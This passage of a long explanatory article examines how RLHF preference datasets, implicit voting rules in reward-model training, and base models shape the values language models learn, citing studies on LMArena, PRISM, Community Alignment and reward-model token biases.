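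The researchers also used the refusal finding to test whether an expressed preference affects what a reward model learns. They read the LMArena pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature. Typically, one response declined a sexual or otherwise toxic request and the other complied, and users almost always chose the one that complied. A reward model trained on LMArena had learned to prefer unsafe answers, scoring 8.9% on the safety questions in the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained again, the safety score rose by 37 points, to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other parts of the benchmark.

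So a small, identifiable part of the data caused much of the problem, though the repaired model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. In those 1,000 pairs, the researchers replaced the judgement of LMArena's users with their own. That is defensible for content of this kind, but the new labels reflect the researchers' values and are not a more accurate record of what the users preferred.

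### Asking for diverse values

Editing labels can't help when the responses don't differ. Zhang and colleagues tested how often that happens. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and prepared responses that leaned towards opposite values. They used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression. About 15,000 people in five countries chose the responses they liked best. Within every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions.

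In English, all 21 models that the researchers tested wrote almost entirely secular, self-expressive responses, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. Developers usually collect candidate responses by sampling independently from a model, with some randomness in the choice of words. Only 15% of sets of four responses produced this way included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. More randomness didn't reliably widen the range of values, because different words can express the same values.

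The researchers got more varied responses by telling a single model to write four at once that "represent diverse values". The instruction named no particular values, but the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60% and the share with a survival response to 53%. This worked because the model had its earlier responses in context and could make the next one different.

They then tested whether this changes what training can learn. A GPT-4o judge labelled pairs of responses to PRISM's prompts, always favouring one value, for example by choosing the more traditional response. This avoided the inconsistency and mixed motives of human annotators. Even so, models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses beat the untuned model on the target value only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on responses sampled for diverse values won roughly 70–90% of the time. The same judge graded the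 results, so people might not notice the difference. Still, the experiment shows that fine-tuning on perfectly consistent labels can barely shift a model towards the annotator's value when the dataset's value gaps, the differences in values between chosen and rejected responses, are small.

Community Alignment uses this technique. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four responses come from the instruction and the fourth is an ordinary reply from a Llama model. Movva and colleagues saw the effect in their features. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same guidance for starting conversations about values, but the responses they compared varied in different ways. In PRISM, the responses differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages at all. The strongest expressed preference in PRISM, worth 44 points, is for an informative answer of several sentences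 over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. In Community Alignment, the responses differ in substance, covering tradition, community, luxury, spirituality, and the environment.

### Why does sustainability lose?

In the Community Alignment dataset, a response's win rate is 34 points lower when it emphasises sustainability and eco-friendly options. This appears to be a clear preference about a value, and a reader could conclude that the annotators don't care about the environment.

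Annotators may have rejected responses that raised environmental concerns because those responses were unhelpful, even if they cared about the climate themselves. One user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event. The chosen response recommended a black tuxedo, while the rejected one said sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices and suggested renting. Another user asked for help building a first website, and the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Movva and colleagues favour this explanation and point out that 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

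The rest of the feature list supports them. Responses that stress community ties, technological solutions, the arts, education or mindfulness also lose, and those with cultural or spiritual reflections lose by 25 points. It is unlikely that the annotators oppose all of these. A simpler explanation is that people who ask for practical help don't want a theme added to it. The sampling method probably made such additions common, because a model told to write four answers with diverse values will add values even when the question is about tuxedos.

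But irrelevance may not fully explain the penalty for sustainability. The penalty is among the five that vary most between annotators, and the researchers' estimates imply that about one annotator in ten favours such responses. It also differs significantly by country and political views. This variation is easier to explain if some annotators were reacting to the value as well as to the digression. One annotator, for instance, said they chose a restaurant recommendation partly for its local and sustainable ingredients.

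The label is the same whether an annotator rejected sustainability as a value or the digression about it. To tell which, someone would have to compare responses to questions where sustainability matters, such as how to heat an old house, or read the annotators' explanations. Reward model training includes neither the comparisons nor the explanations unless the developer adds them. The model may learn to lower the score whenever a response mentions sustainability, even when the question is about heating the house.

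### Did people choose by values at all?

PRISM can be used to check this, because its participants said what mattered to them both before and after choosing. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of its responses in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. Of the seven qualities the researchers analysed, helpfulness had the highest average rating, at 90 out of 100, and reflecting "my values or cultural perspectives" had the lowest, at 54.

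The researchers then looked at which properties of the text correlated with high ratings. Length, which wasn't in the survey, had the strongest correlation. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher out of 100. Lists and headings were associated with ratings about 2 points higher, and refusals or reminders that the speaker is an AI with ratings about 2 points lower. Together with positive sentiment and phrases of praise, these properties explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as seven text measures designed to match the qualities in the survey.

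Those measures were crude. The measure for values, for example, was how similar a response was to the participant's self-description. Chen and colleagues got a different result when they instead used other participants' opinions of each model. People who gave a quality higher priority rated models more highly if others perceived those models as strong on it. So participants' stated priorities do show up in their ratings, but through impressions of the models, which a word count or a list of phrases can miss.

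The reasons participants gave for their choices depended on how they were asked. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the free-text feedback from PRISM's conversations about values and controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the feedback cited agreement with the participant's values as a reason for the choice, while 55.7% cited helpfulness and 29.5% cited factual accuracy. But when PRISM participants rated how much each quality had mattered to a choice, the average was 67 out of 100 for reflecting their values and 83 for helpfulness. People may overstate a reason when they see it on a form, or leave it out when nobody asks about it. Someone who writes that an answer about abortion was "helpful" may partly mean that they agreed with it.

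Yao and colleagues sorted the pairs into four equal groups by how much the two responses differed in values. From the smallest gap to the largest, the share of feedback mentioning values was 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%. Some gap seems necessary for people to mention values often, but a larger one didn't raise the share further, as it should have if values drove many of these choices. Yao's team concludes that researchers should ask people to rank the values behind a judgement instead of inferring them from preferences.

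### Value categories made by hand

Most features in Movva's lists are not values. For HH-RLHF they include asking a closing question, mentioning children and not referring to robots or aliens. Neither fairness nor rights is among the 24. With only 32 features available, a difference that appears in a few pairs per thousand is unlikely to get its own feature, so its absence is weak evidence that workers never faced a choice about justice.

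An earlier audit, *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), first derived seven categories of human values from work in nine journals in philosophy and related fields. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 preferences from HH-RLHF. Information seeking accounted for 37%, wisdom and knowledge for 31%, and justice, human rights and animal rights for only 3%. The team trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, and the justice and rights category was the least common in all three.

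Fixed categories allow comparisons across datasets. They can also reveal that something is missing, unlike a method that lists only the most common differences. The annotators applied the categories consistently, with an agreement score of 0.85 out of 1.

Obi and colleagues labelled whole exchanges, including the user's request, so the categories describe what users wanted, not what the workers preferred. Asking where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, asking which military branch is largest counts as wisdom, and asking for the fastest way to lose ten pounds counts as well-being. The 37% means that many people asked practical questions, and the 3% means that few conversations touched on rights.

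A response's category also doesn't show which side the response takes. In one exchange, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant plays along with a joke about redefining the word "woman". The researchers classified the response under civility and tolerance, and noted with concern that it was the chosen response.

The classifier found almost the same values in the chosen and rejected texts. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.8% of the chosen ones and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. This similarity may come from the method rather than from indifference among the workers. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair share the entire conversation up to the last reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens, so in longer conversations it may have read the same words in both texts. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) still uses the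 classifier's labels as the value classes of HH-RLHF's preference pairs.

Newer work keeps the hand-made values but compares the two responses. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes selecting values that only one response in a pair expresses, then building training sets in which the chosen response is the one that expresses a given value, such as honesty. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), a language model estimates, for each of 66 values, the probability that a judge who held that value would prefer response A, prefer response B, or have no preference. The third option identifies pairs in which a value is not at stake, which a fixed category can't do.

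This shows much more clearly what a dataset could measure. It still can't show which value an annotator acted on when several values favour the same response, as in the first five pairs that Ruth, Omar and Petra labelled.

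## Whose values does the model learn when annotators disagree?

People can have settled values, see them at stake in a pair of responses, and still disagree. Ruth and Omar would give opposite labels on the bereaved man's question every time they were asked. When a developer pools such labels, the reward model gives each response one score, so training has to combine many people's rankings into one. Training therefore acts as a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose the rule. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that machine-learning systems often apply such rules "without explicit normative scrutiny".

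### The voting rule inside the loss

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks responses by a voting method called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other responses. On a ranked ballot, this amounts to giving each candidate a point for every candidate ranked below it.

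The proof assumes unlimited data, equally many comparisons of every pair, and a network that can give any response any score. Training then settles where, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c).$$

The left side adds up the win rates the model predicts for $a$, and the right side adds up the win rates of $a$ in the data. Only the totals have to match, so the model can be wrong about individual pairs. The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, so the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest score. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

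Of the three answers to the daughter whose father has dementia, A advises her to ask him for a story about his wife, B to tell him the truth once and change the subject, and C to tell him the truth every time. Suppose 60% of annotators put comfort first and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% object to leaving him with a false belief and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
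|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

60% of annotators prefer A to B, but the model ranks B first because B beats C on every ballot. B's fitted score is 0.31 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, when only 40% do. With DPO's default $\beta$ of 0.1 and a reference policy equally likely to write either answer, the best policy writes B about 21 times as often as A.

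C is nobody's first choice, yet A would win without it. The result also depends on how often C appears. If both answers in every pair are random samples from a model, B ranks first when more than a fifth of the samples are versions of C, and A ranks first when fewer are, even though the annotators' opinions are the same. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity especially natural with language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of the same few answers. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies. It works, but someone has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as copies.

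### A mild majority against a strong minority

Now suppose there are only two answers, and everyone always picks their favourite. A is worth one point more than B to each of the 60% of annotators who prefer it, and B is worth ten points more than A to each of the other 40%. B is therefore better by 3.4 points on average, but A wins 60% of comparisons, so the learned gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, in favour of A. At $\beta=0.1$, this gap makes A about 58 times as likely as B. The gap would be the same if the strengths were reversed, because the labels record only which answer each person chose.

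Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some poorer users never learn how they could afford college.

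Siththaranjan and colleagues use a pair of cases to prove that no method can always recover average utility from pooled comparisons. Suppose two populations of annotators are each split evenly between A and B. In the first, B gives its supporters three points more utility than A and gives everyone else one point less. In the second, B gives its supporters one point more and everyone else three points less. B is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, but both populations produce the same labels.

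Labels can contain some information about how strongly people feel if people choose less consistently when they care little. If the 60% chose A only 73% of the time and the other 40% always chose B, A would be chosen in 44% of all comparisons, so B would win. The effect soon levels off because someone who cares a great deal can't choose B more than 100% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues that the largest possible loss of average welfare grows as annotators become more decisive. Consistent labels, which developers usually want, therefore contain less evidence of how much people care.

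Ignoring intensity also has advantages. When there are many candidate responses, the Borda count replaces how strongly each person feels about a response with its percentile in that person's ranking, so nobody gains influence by feeling more strongly than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Average utility also requires a common scale for different people's feelings, which annotation forms don't provide.

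### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they received or what day it was. They propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to ten possible scores. Training makes a random draw from the chosen response's distribution likely to exceed one from the rejected response's.

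Comparisons can reveal annotator disagreement because a divisive response wins about half the time against both good and bad responses, whereas a mediocre response that everyone judges the same way beats the bad ones and loses to the good ones.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which workers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In the original data, the criterion could be guessed from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

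| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten scores, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by the low end of their range of scores penalises those that do badly under either criterion. This more than halved the ten-score model's preference for harmful responses without reducing helpfulness. In the version with an average and a variance, that preference fell less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy dropped by two points.

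The method also detected that something was missing from the data. In the version with a variance, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores when all labels concerned helpfulness and 77% when all concerned harmlessness, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. However, they had built an unusually sharp conflict into the data, and GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion. They tested the reward models' rankings but didn't use the models to train a chatbot.

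A wide spread can come from two camps with opposite values, an ambiguous instruction, or annotators who have no opinion and guess. To tell these apart, a developer would need to know who gave each label or ask some people twice. Using the 1st percentile is also a value judgement, since it gives the most weight to whoever likes a response least. That makes sense when a response explains how to commit a crime, but it could rule out any firm answer to a contested moral question.

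### The same ballots under other rules

Other training methods amount to other voting rules, and some of them would choose a different answer for the daughter.

| Method | Voting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train on every label | Borda count | B |
| Keep only the majority's label for each pair, then train | Copeland's rule, which counts the rivals a response beats | A |
| Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no other policy beats on average | Maximal lottery | A |
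| Follow an annotator drawn at random | Random dictatorship | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair to remove noise, which would change the winner here. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents loss functions that match several classical voting rules, so that a developer can choose a rule deliberately. No rule satisfies everyone. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every way of combining rankings of three or more options violates at least one of a few modest-looking conditions.

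One of those conditions is unanimity, which requires a ranking to put one response above another if every annotator prefers it. Borda count meets this condition, and so do reward models that can score every response independently. Real reward models use the same parameters for all responses, so their scores aren't independent. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model that adds up weighted features can put one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. Training gives priority to comparisons that are common or involve large differences, and it may get a small difference wrong even when everyone agrees on it.

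Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that this failure can still occur with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width, given suitable limits on their parameters. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, since a large crowd is rarely unanimous. A response could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more harmful. The proofs use specially constructed examples, so they don't establish how often this happens in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that weighted-sum models respect unanimity, under suitable assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and all differences are equally large. Even then, the model may not reproduce the majority's ranking.

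### When a false label pays

Under Borda count, annotators can gain by lying. In the dementia example, the comfort-first group wants A, but B wins. Its members could claim to prefer C, their least favorite answer, to B. If slightly more than a fifth of all annotators, or about a third of the group, did this, B's average would fall below 0.6 and A would win.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person values a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, and that training and use involve the same questions. The trained model chooses between two options with the probability its scores imply. They prove that, averaged over all questions, such a model affects each person exactly as if it answered every question by following a randomly drawn labeller.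 If everyone labels each pair by their true favourite, nobody can gain by lying, because a false label only raises the chance of an answer they dislike.

These results concern different uses of the scores. The random labeller result applies to a model that reproduces the annotators' disagreement, choosing sometimes A and sometimes B. Annotators gain by lying about C when the developer pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring response, as a small $\beta$ does. Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that annotators gain by exaggerating when their honest choices would vary. For example, someone who would honestly choose A 73% of the time gains by choosing A every time.

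Keeping a separate reward function for each annotator doesn't remove the problem. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study one such method, which maximises average welfare. In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can ruin the result by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that if annotators can never gain by lying under a method, that method can achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where $k$ is the number of annotators. Their own method takes the median of the annotators' estimated preferences, which limits how far one person can move the result. Under further assumptions, annotators gain little by lying, and the method approaches the best policy as the number of annotators and the amount of data increase.

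Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much average welfare would be lost on real choices by following a random annotator instead of maximising that average. The loss was 16% on kidney allocation, 26% on Community Alignment, 31% on food donations and 42% on the Moral Machine experiment's dilemmas about self-driving cars. It was larger where people were more evenly divided.

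All of this is about what annotators could gain, and is little evidence of how often they try. A contractor who labels a few hundred pairs for an hourly wage has little reason to plan a campaign against answer B, but an organised group voting on a public website might have one.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

If labels from one group are scarce, the developer can give them more weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, a developer who knows who gave each label and can weight people differently on different questions can make training recover any weighted average of the annotators' preferences, including the one that maximises total welfare. If everyone counts equally on every question, at most one model fits the pooled labels exactly, and asking a different mix of questions doesn't change which one.

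Reweighting annotators can't give the model preferences outside the range of theirs. On each question, the difference between two replies' scores must lie between the smallest and largest differences that any annotator would give. If no annotator would favour a reply that draws on religious faith, no reweighting will produce a model that does.

The weights also have to come from somewhere other than the labels. In the second example, B wins only if each of its supporters counts more than one and a half times as much as each supporter of A. That would be right if B's supporters care ten times as much and wrong if A's supporters do, but the labels are the same in both cases. Better data can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions,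 two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population and how common each is, provided the dataset records which labels came from the same person.

Developers can also guarantee each person a minimum level of welfare, though someone has to decide how high it should be. When Wojtowicz and colleagues modelled 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, pooled training left some worse off than if the model had chosen at random. So did following a random annotator, and even maximising average welfare. Setting a minimum removed the worst outcomes but lowered the average.

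Other problems arise before anyone combines the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who provide evidence (about what a population prefers, for example), and those who have the authority to decide. A developer who wants annotators to extend the designers' judgement can reasonably screen out people who disagree with the company's researchers. But if the labels are meant to represent the public, this screening removes disagreement they should capture, and a fairer voting rule can't recover it later.

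### One shared answer or many

The case for Borda count is that a shared assistant has to give some answer, and B is a reasonable one. Everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of annotators put A last and 60% put C last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrower majority. Critics reply that it systematically favours bland answers over distinctive ones. The dementia example doesn't settle the matter, because B is a sensible answer in its own right, and a compromise could just as easily be an answer that nobody finds offensive or useful.

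*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues against seeking any compromise. Averaging suppresses minority views, and reward models predict the preferences of minority annotators poorly even when they predict the majority's well. A personalised assistant could give the comforting answer to one user and the candid answer to another. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) takes a middle course. Its method learns a few basic reward functions from everyone's comparisons and represents each annotator as a weighted mix of them. It then combines the annotators' preferences using an explicit voting rule. Developers can inspect and change that rule, which is much harder when it is implicit in a loss function.

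Personalisation also has problems. A model that learns from one user's choices has little data, and it could easily treat a preference for warm wording as a belief about honesty. It may also learn to tell people what they want to hear. And many moral questions affect people other than the user. Personalising the answer to the daughter would let her values decide between comfort and candour, but that choice also determines whether her father hears about his wife's death.

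## How much comes from the comparisons and how much from the model underneath?

However a developer combines the annotators' choices, the trained model's answers also depend on the reference policy, the model that preference training starts from, which can already answer the question. Under both RLHF and DPO, the best policy's odds of writing one response over another are the reference policy's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the gap between the two responses' scores. Suppose the reference policy is nine times as likely to give the daughter a comforting answer as a candid one. If annotators split evenly between the two, the scores are equal, the factor is one, and the trained model still writes the comforting answer nine times as often.

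In practice, the influences of the comparisons and the underlying model are harder to separate. The reward model may retain some tendencies of the language model it started from, and the reference policy reflects both pretraining and SFT.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced one way to look for inherited leanings, exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Google's Gemma 2 models have about 256,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 3 models about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code. Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token answer, so nobody has to guess in advance which words will matter.

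One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom". The preference data can't explain that difference, but model size might, since the two models also differed in size.

Some results seem to come from the comparisons. Both models gave very low scores to certain words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

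The researchers then compared how ten reward models ranked tokens. Models that shared a base model gave more similar rankings, but this effect was no longer statistically significant at the usual level once the analysis included each model's position on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The effects of base model and leaderboard position were hard to tell apart in this sample because the three highest-placed models were all built on Gemma and the next six all on Llama.

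### Freedom and love

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten reward models on 54 prompts with slightly different wording, half asking for the greatest thing ever and half for the worst. They also used a psychology dictionary that lists words of agency, which concern a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

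In response to the positive prompts, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which wouldn't happen if a model simply gave high scores to communion words in any context. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

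The contrast is only relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words for both models. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave a less clear result. Under positive prompts, Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, and Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed under negative prompts. Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher under both kinds of prompt, which suggests a bias towards the words themselves more than towards the values.

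The researchers then found the agency and communion split in the underlying models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. It appeared in the probabilities that both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions assigned to 82 nouns.

To search the whole vocabulary, they borrowed DPO's idea of an implicit reward and treated Llama as if someone had produced it by fine-tuning Gemma. A token's reward is then the log of the ratio between Llama's probability for it, $q$, and Gemma's, $p$. By itself this ratio gives a huge reward to a token with a probability of one in a billion under Llama and one in a trillion under Gemma, although neither model would ever write it. So they weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

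$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p).$$

If Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%, the word scores −0.44, while a junk token scores almost zero. As a check, a copy of Gemma was trained to answer with ten words such as "authority" and "obedience", and those ten came out at the top of the list.

Between the real models, "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" came second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew as the models got larger. A weakness of the measure is that it covers only an answer's first token. "Un" and "Har", which ranked third and seventh on Llama's side, may well be the beginnings of "Unconditional love" and "Harmony", which would make Llama's answers more communal than they appear from the list.

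### The same comparisons on different models

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with the same settings on the same preference pairs. Any difference remaining after training therefore can't come from the annotators.

When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 comparison pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between them was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and stopped closing about a third of the way through training. While the gap was narrowing, the comparisons led the Gemma-based model to raise its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lower them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". They led the Llama-based model to raise its scores for "marriages" and "families"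 and lower them for "accuracy".

The researchers repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The gap between Llama and Gemma was smaller with more pairs, and it took roughly 100,000 to offset it. That is feasible, since several public datasets are larger. But this didn't hold for a third model, Qwen2.5 3B, which leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its gap with Llama showed no sign of narrowing during training on Skywork, and its gaps with both other models remained after 106,000 pairs from the second collection.

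Two reward models from other developers still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings. The researchers' own method could have had a similar but milder effect, because they trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged.

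These experiments test reward models on questions that the comparisons cover least. Hardly any preference pair is about the greatest thing in the world, so the labels barely constrain the scores for "freedom" and "love", and the starting network determines the rest. The gap might be much smaller on requests that the pairs cover well. But many moral questions are also rare in preference data, and the one-word test may be a fair guide to those.

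Google and Meta had already tuned the two starting models before the experiment began, so the reward models could have inherited some of their leanings from that tuning, not only from the "pretraining" in the paper's title. The split also appears in the purely pretrained versions, which is good evidence that it began before the tuning, but this doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

If a developer builds both the reward model and the policy from Gemma, the same leaning can enter twice, through the reward model's scores and through the reference policy. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the reference policy reduces only the reference policy's influence.

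### Stances during training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, started one stage earlier, with four models that had only been pretrained: Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They tracked each model's stances through training. They selected 550 questions from PRISM, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of 11 topics. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

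SFT changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the smaller Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of tasks and answers generated by an earlier OpenAI model, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. The smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern.

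The examples account for this. Of the WildChat conversations closest to the test questions, 72% were neutral, and about six in ten of the neutral ones sampled were refusals. In Alpaca, 67% of the comparable examples supported the topic.

The researchers then trained the models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used three algorithms: PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy and scores a response by its average log probability per token. They report that this stage caused "minimal to no value drift", which they attribute to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses in most pairs took nearly the same stance. The labels therefore provided little signal for changing the model's own stance.

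"Minimal" understates some of the shifts. With UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under SimPO, and support for immigration rose by 18 points under SimPO. These shifts are smaller than the largest ones during SFT, but larger than the 15-point shift on immigration that Alpaca produced in the smaller Llama model.

On abortion, immigration and climate change, the share of neutral answers fell by 5 to 24 points under every algorithm. This may be because UltraFeedback rewards full, helpful answers. A model that had learned from GPT-3.5 to decline such questions would then start answering them, often taking a side. If so, the comparisons changed the model's stance even though they contained little information about stances.

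The value-gap measure also covers only stances. If two responses are both neutral on abortion but one is more honest or more patronising, the measure would still put the gap between them near zero. The finding therefore doesn't show that these datasets contain little information about honesty or harm. Movva and colleagues, for instance, found a clear preference in HH-RLHF against engaging with violent or illegal requests.

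### When the responses take opposite sides

To test whether the small gap was the cause, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide gap. They collected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two preference datasets and had a large Qwen model write two responses to each, one supporting the position in question and one opposing it. They made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supporting response was always the chosen one and one in which the opposing response always was.

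These are the results for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat, in percentage points.

| Chosen responses | Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Immigration | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Support | Abortion | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Support | Climate action | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Oppose | Immigration | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Oppose | Abortion | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Oppose | Climate action | +4 | +57 | +2 |

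Each number is the change in the share of answers that take the chosen side. DPO changed the model's answers substantially, so preference training can override the stances set by SFT when the two responses in each pair take different stances. This is the paper's best-supported conclusion, and it agrees with Zhang and colleagues, who found that models learned a judge's values far better from responses sampled for diversity.

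The paper's account of DPO is less reliable. According to the paper, DPO strengthens stances that SFT had already made likely and moves only partway towards unlikely ones. Its example of the second case is a 46-point change in support for immigration, but its own table shows that the 46 points are a rise in opposition. The table also contradicts the general claim, because opposition rose by more than 50 points on five of the eleven topics, which makes it the majority stance on each.

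The paper also states that a smaller $\beta$ keeps DPO closer to the reference policy. But its objective implies that a smaller $\beta$ lets the optimal policy move further from the reference. This also matches the paper's explanation of PPO, in which a smaller penalty allows more drift.

Learning rates could explain much of the difference between PPO and DPO, so it is also too early to conclude that PPO preserves values and DPO changes them. The researchers followed published recommendations for each algorithm, which gave DPO a learning rate twenty times that of PPO or SimPO. SimPO moved the model far less than DPO did, even though it has no penalty for drifting from a reference policy.

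PPO also had a much larger effect on models that had learned from Alpaca. When the chosen responses opposed climate action, opposition rose by 42 points under PPO and by 11 under DPO. PPO produced the larger rise in opposition on eight of the eleven topics. The paper prints identical figures for the Llama and Qwen models in this condition, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake, and it isn't clear which model the figures describe. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a general rule that PPO doesn't change models' stances.

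### Undoing an existing leaning

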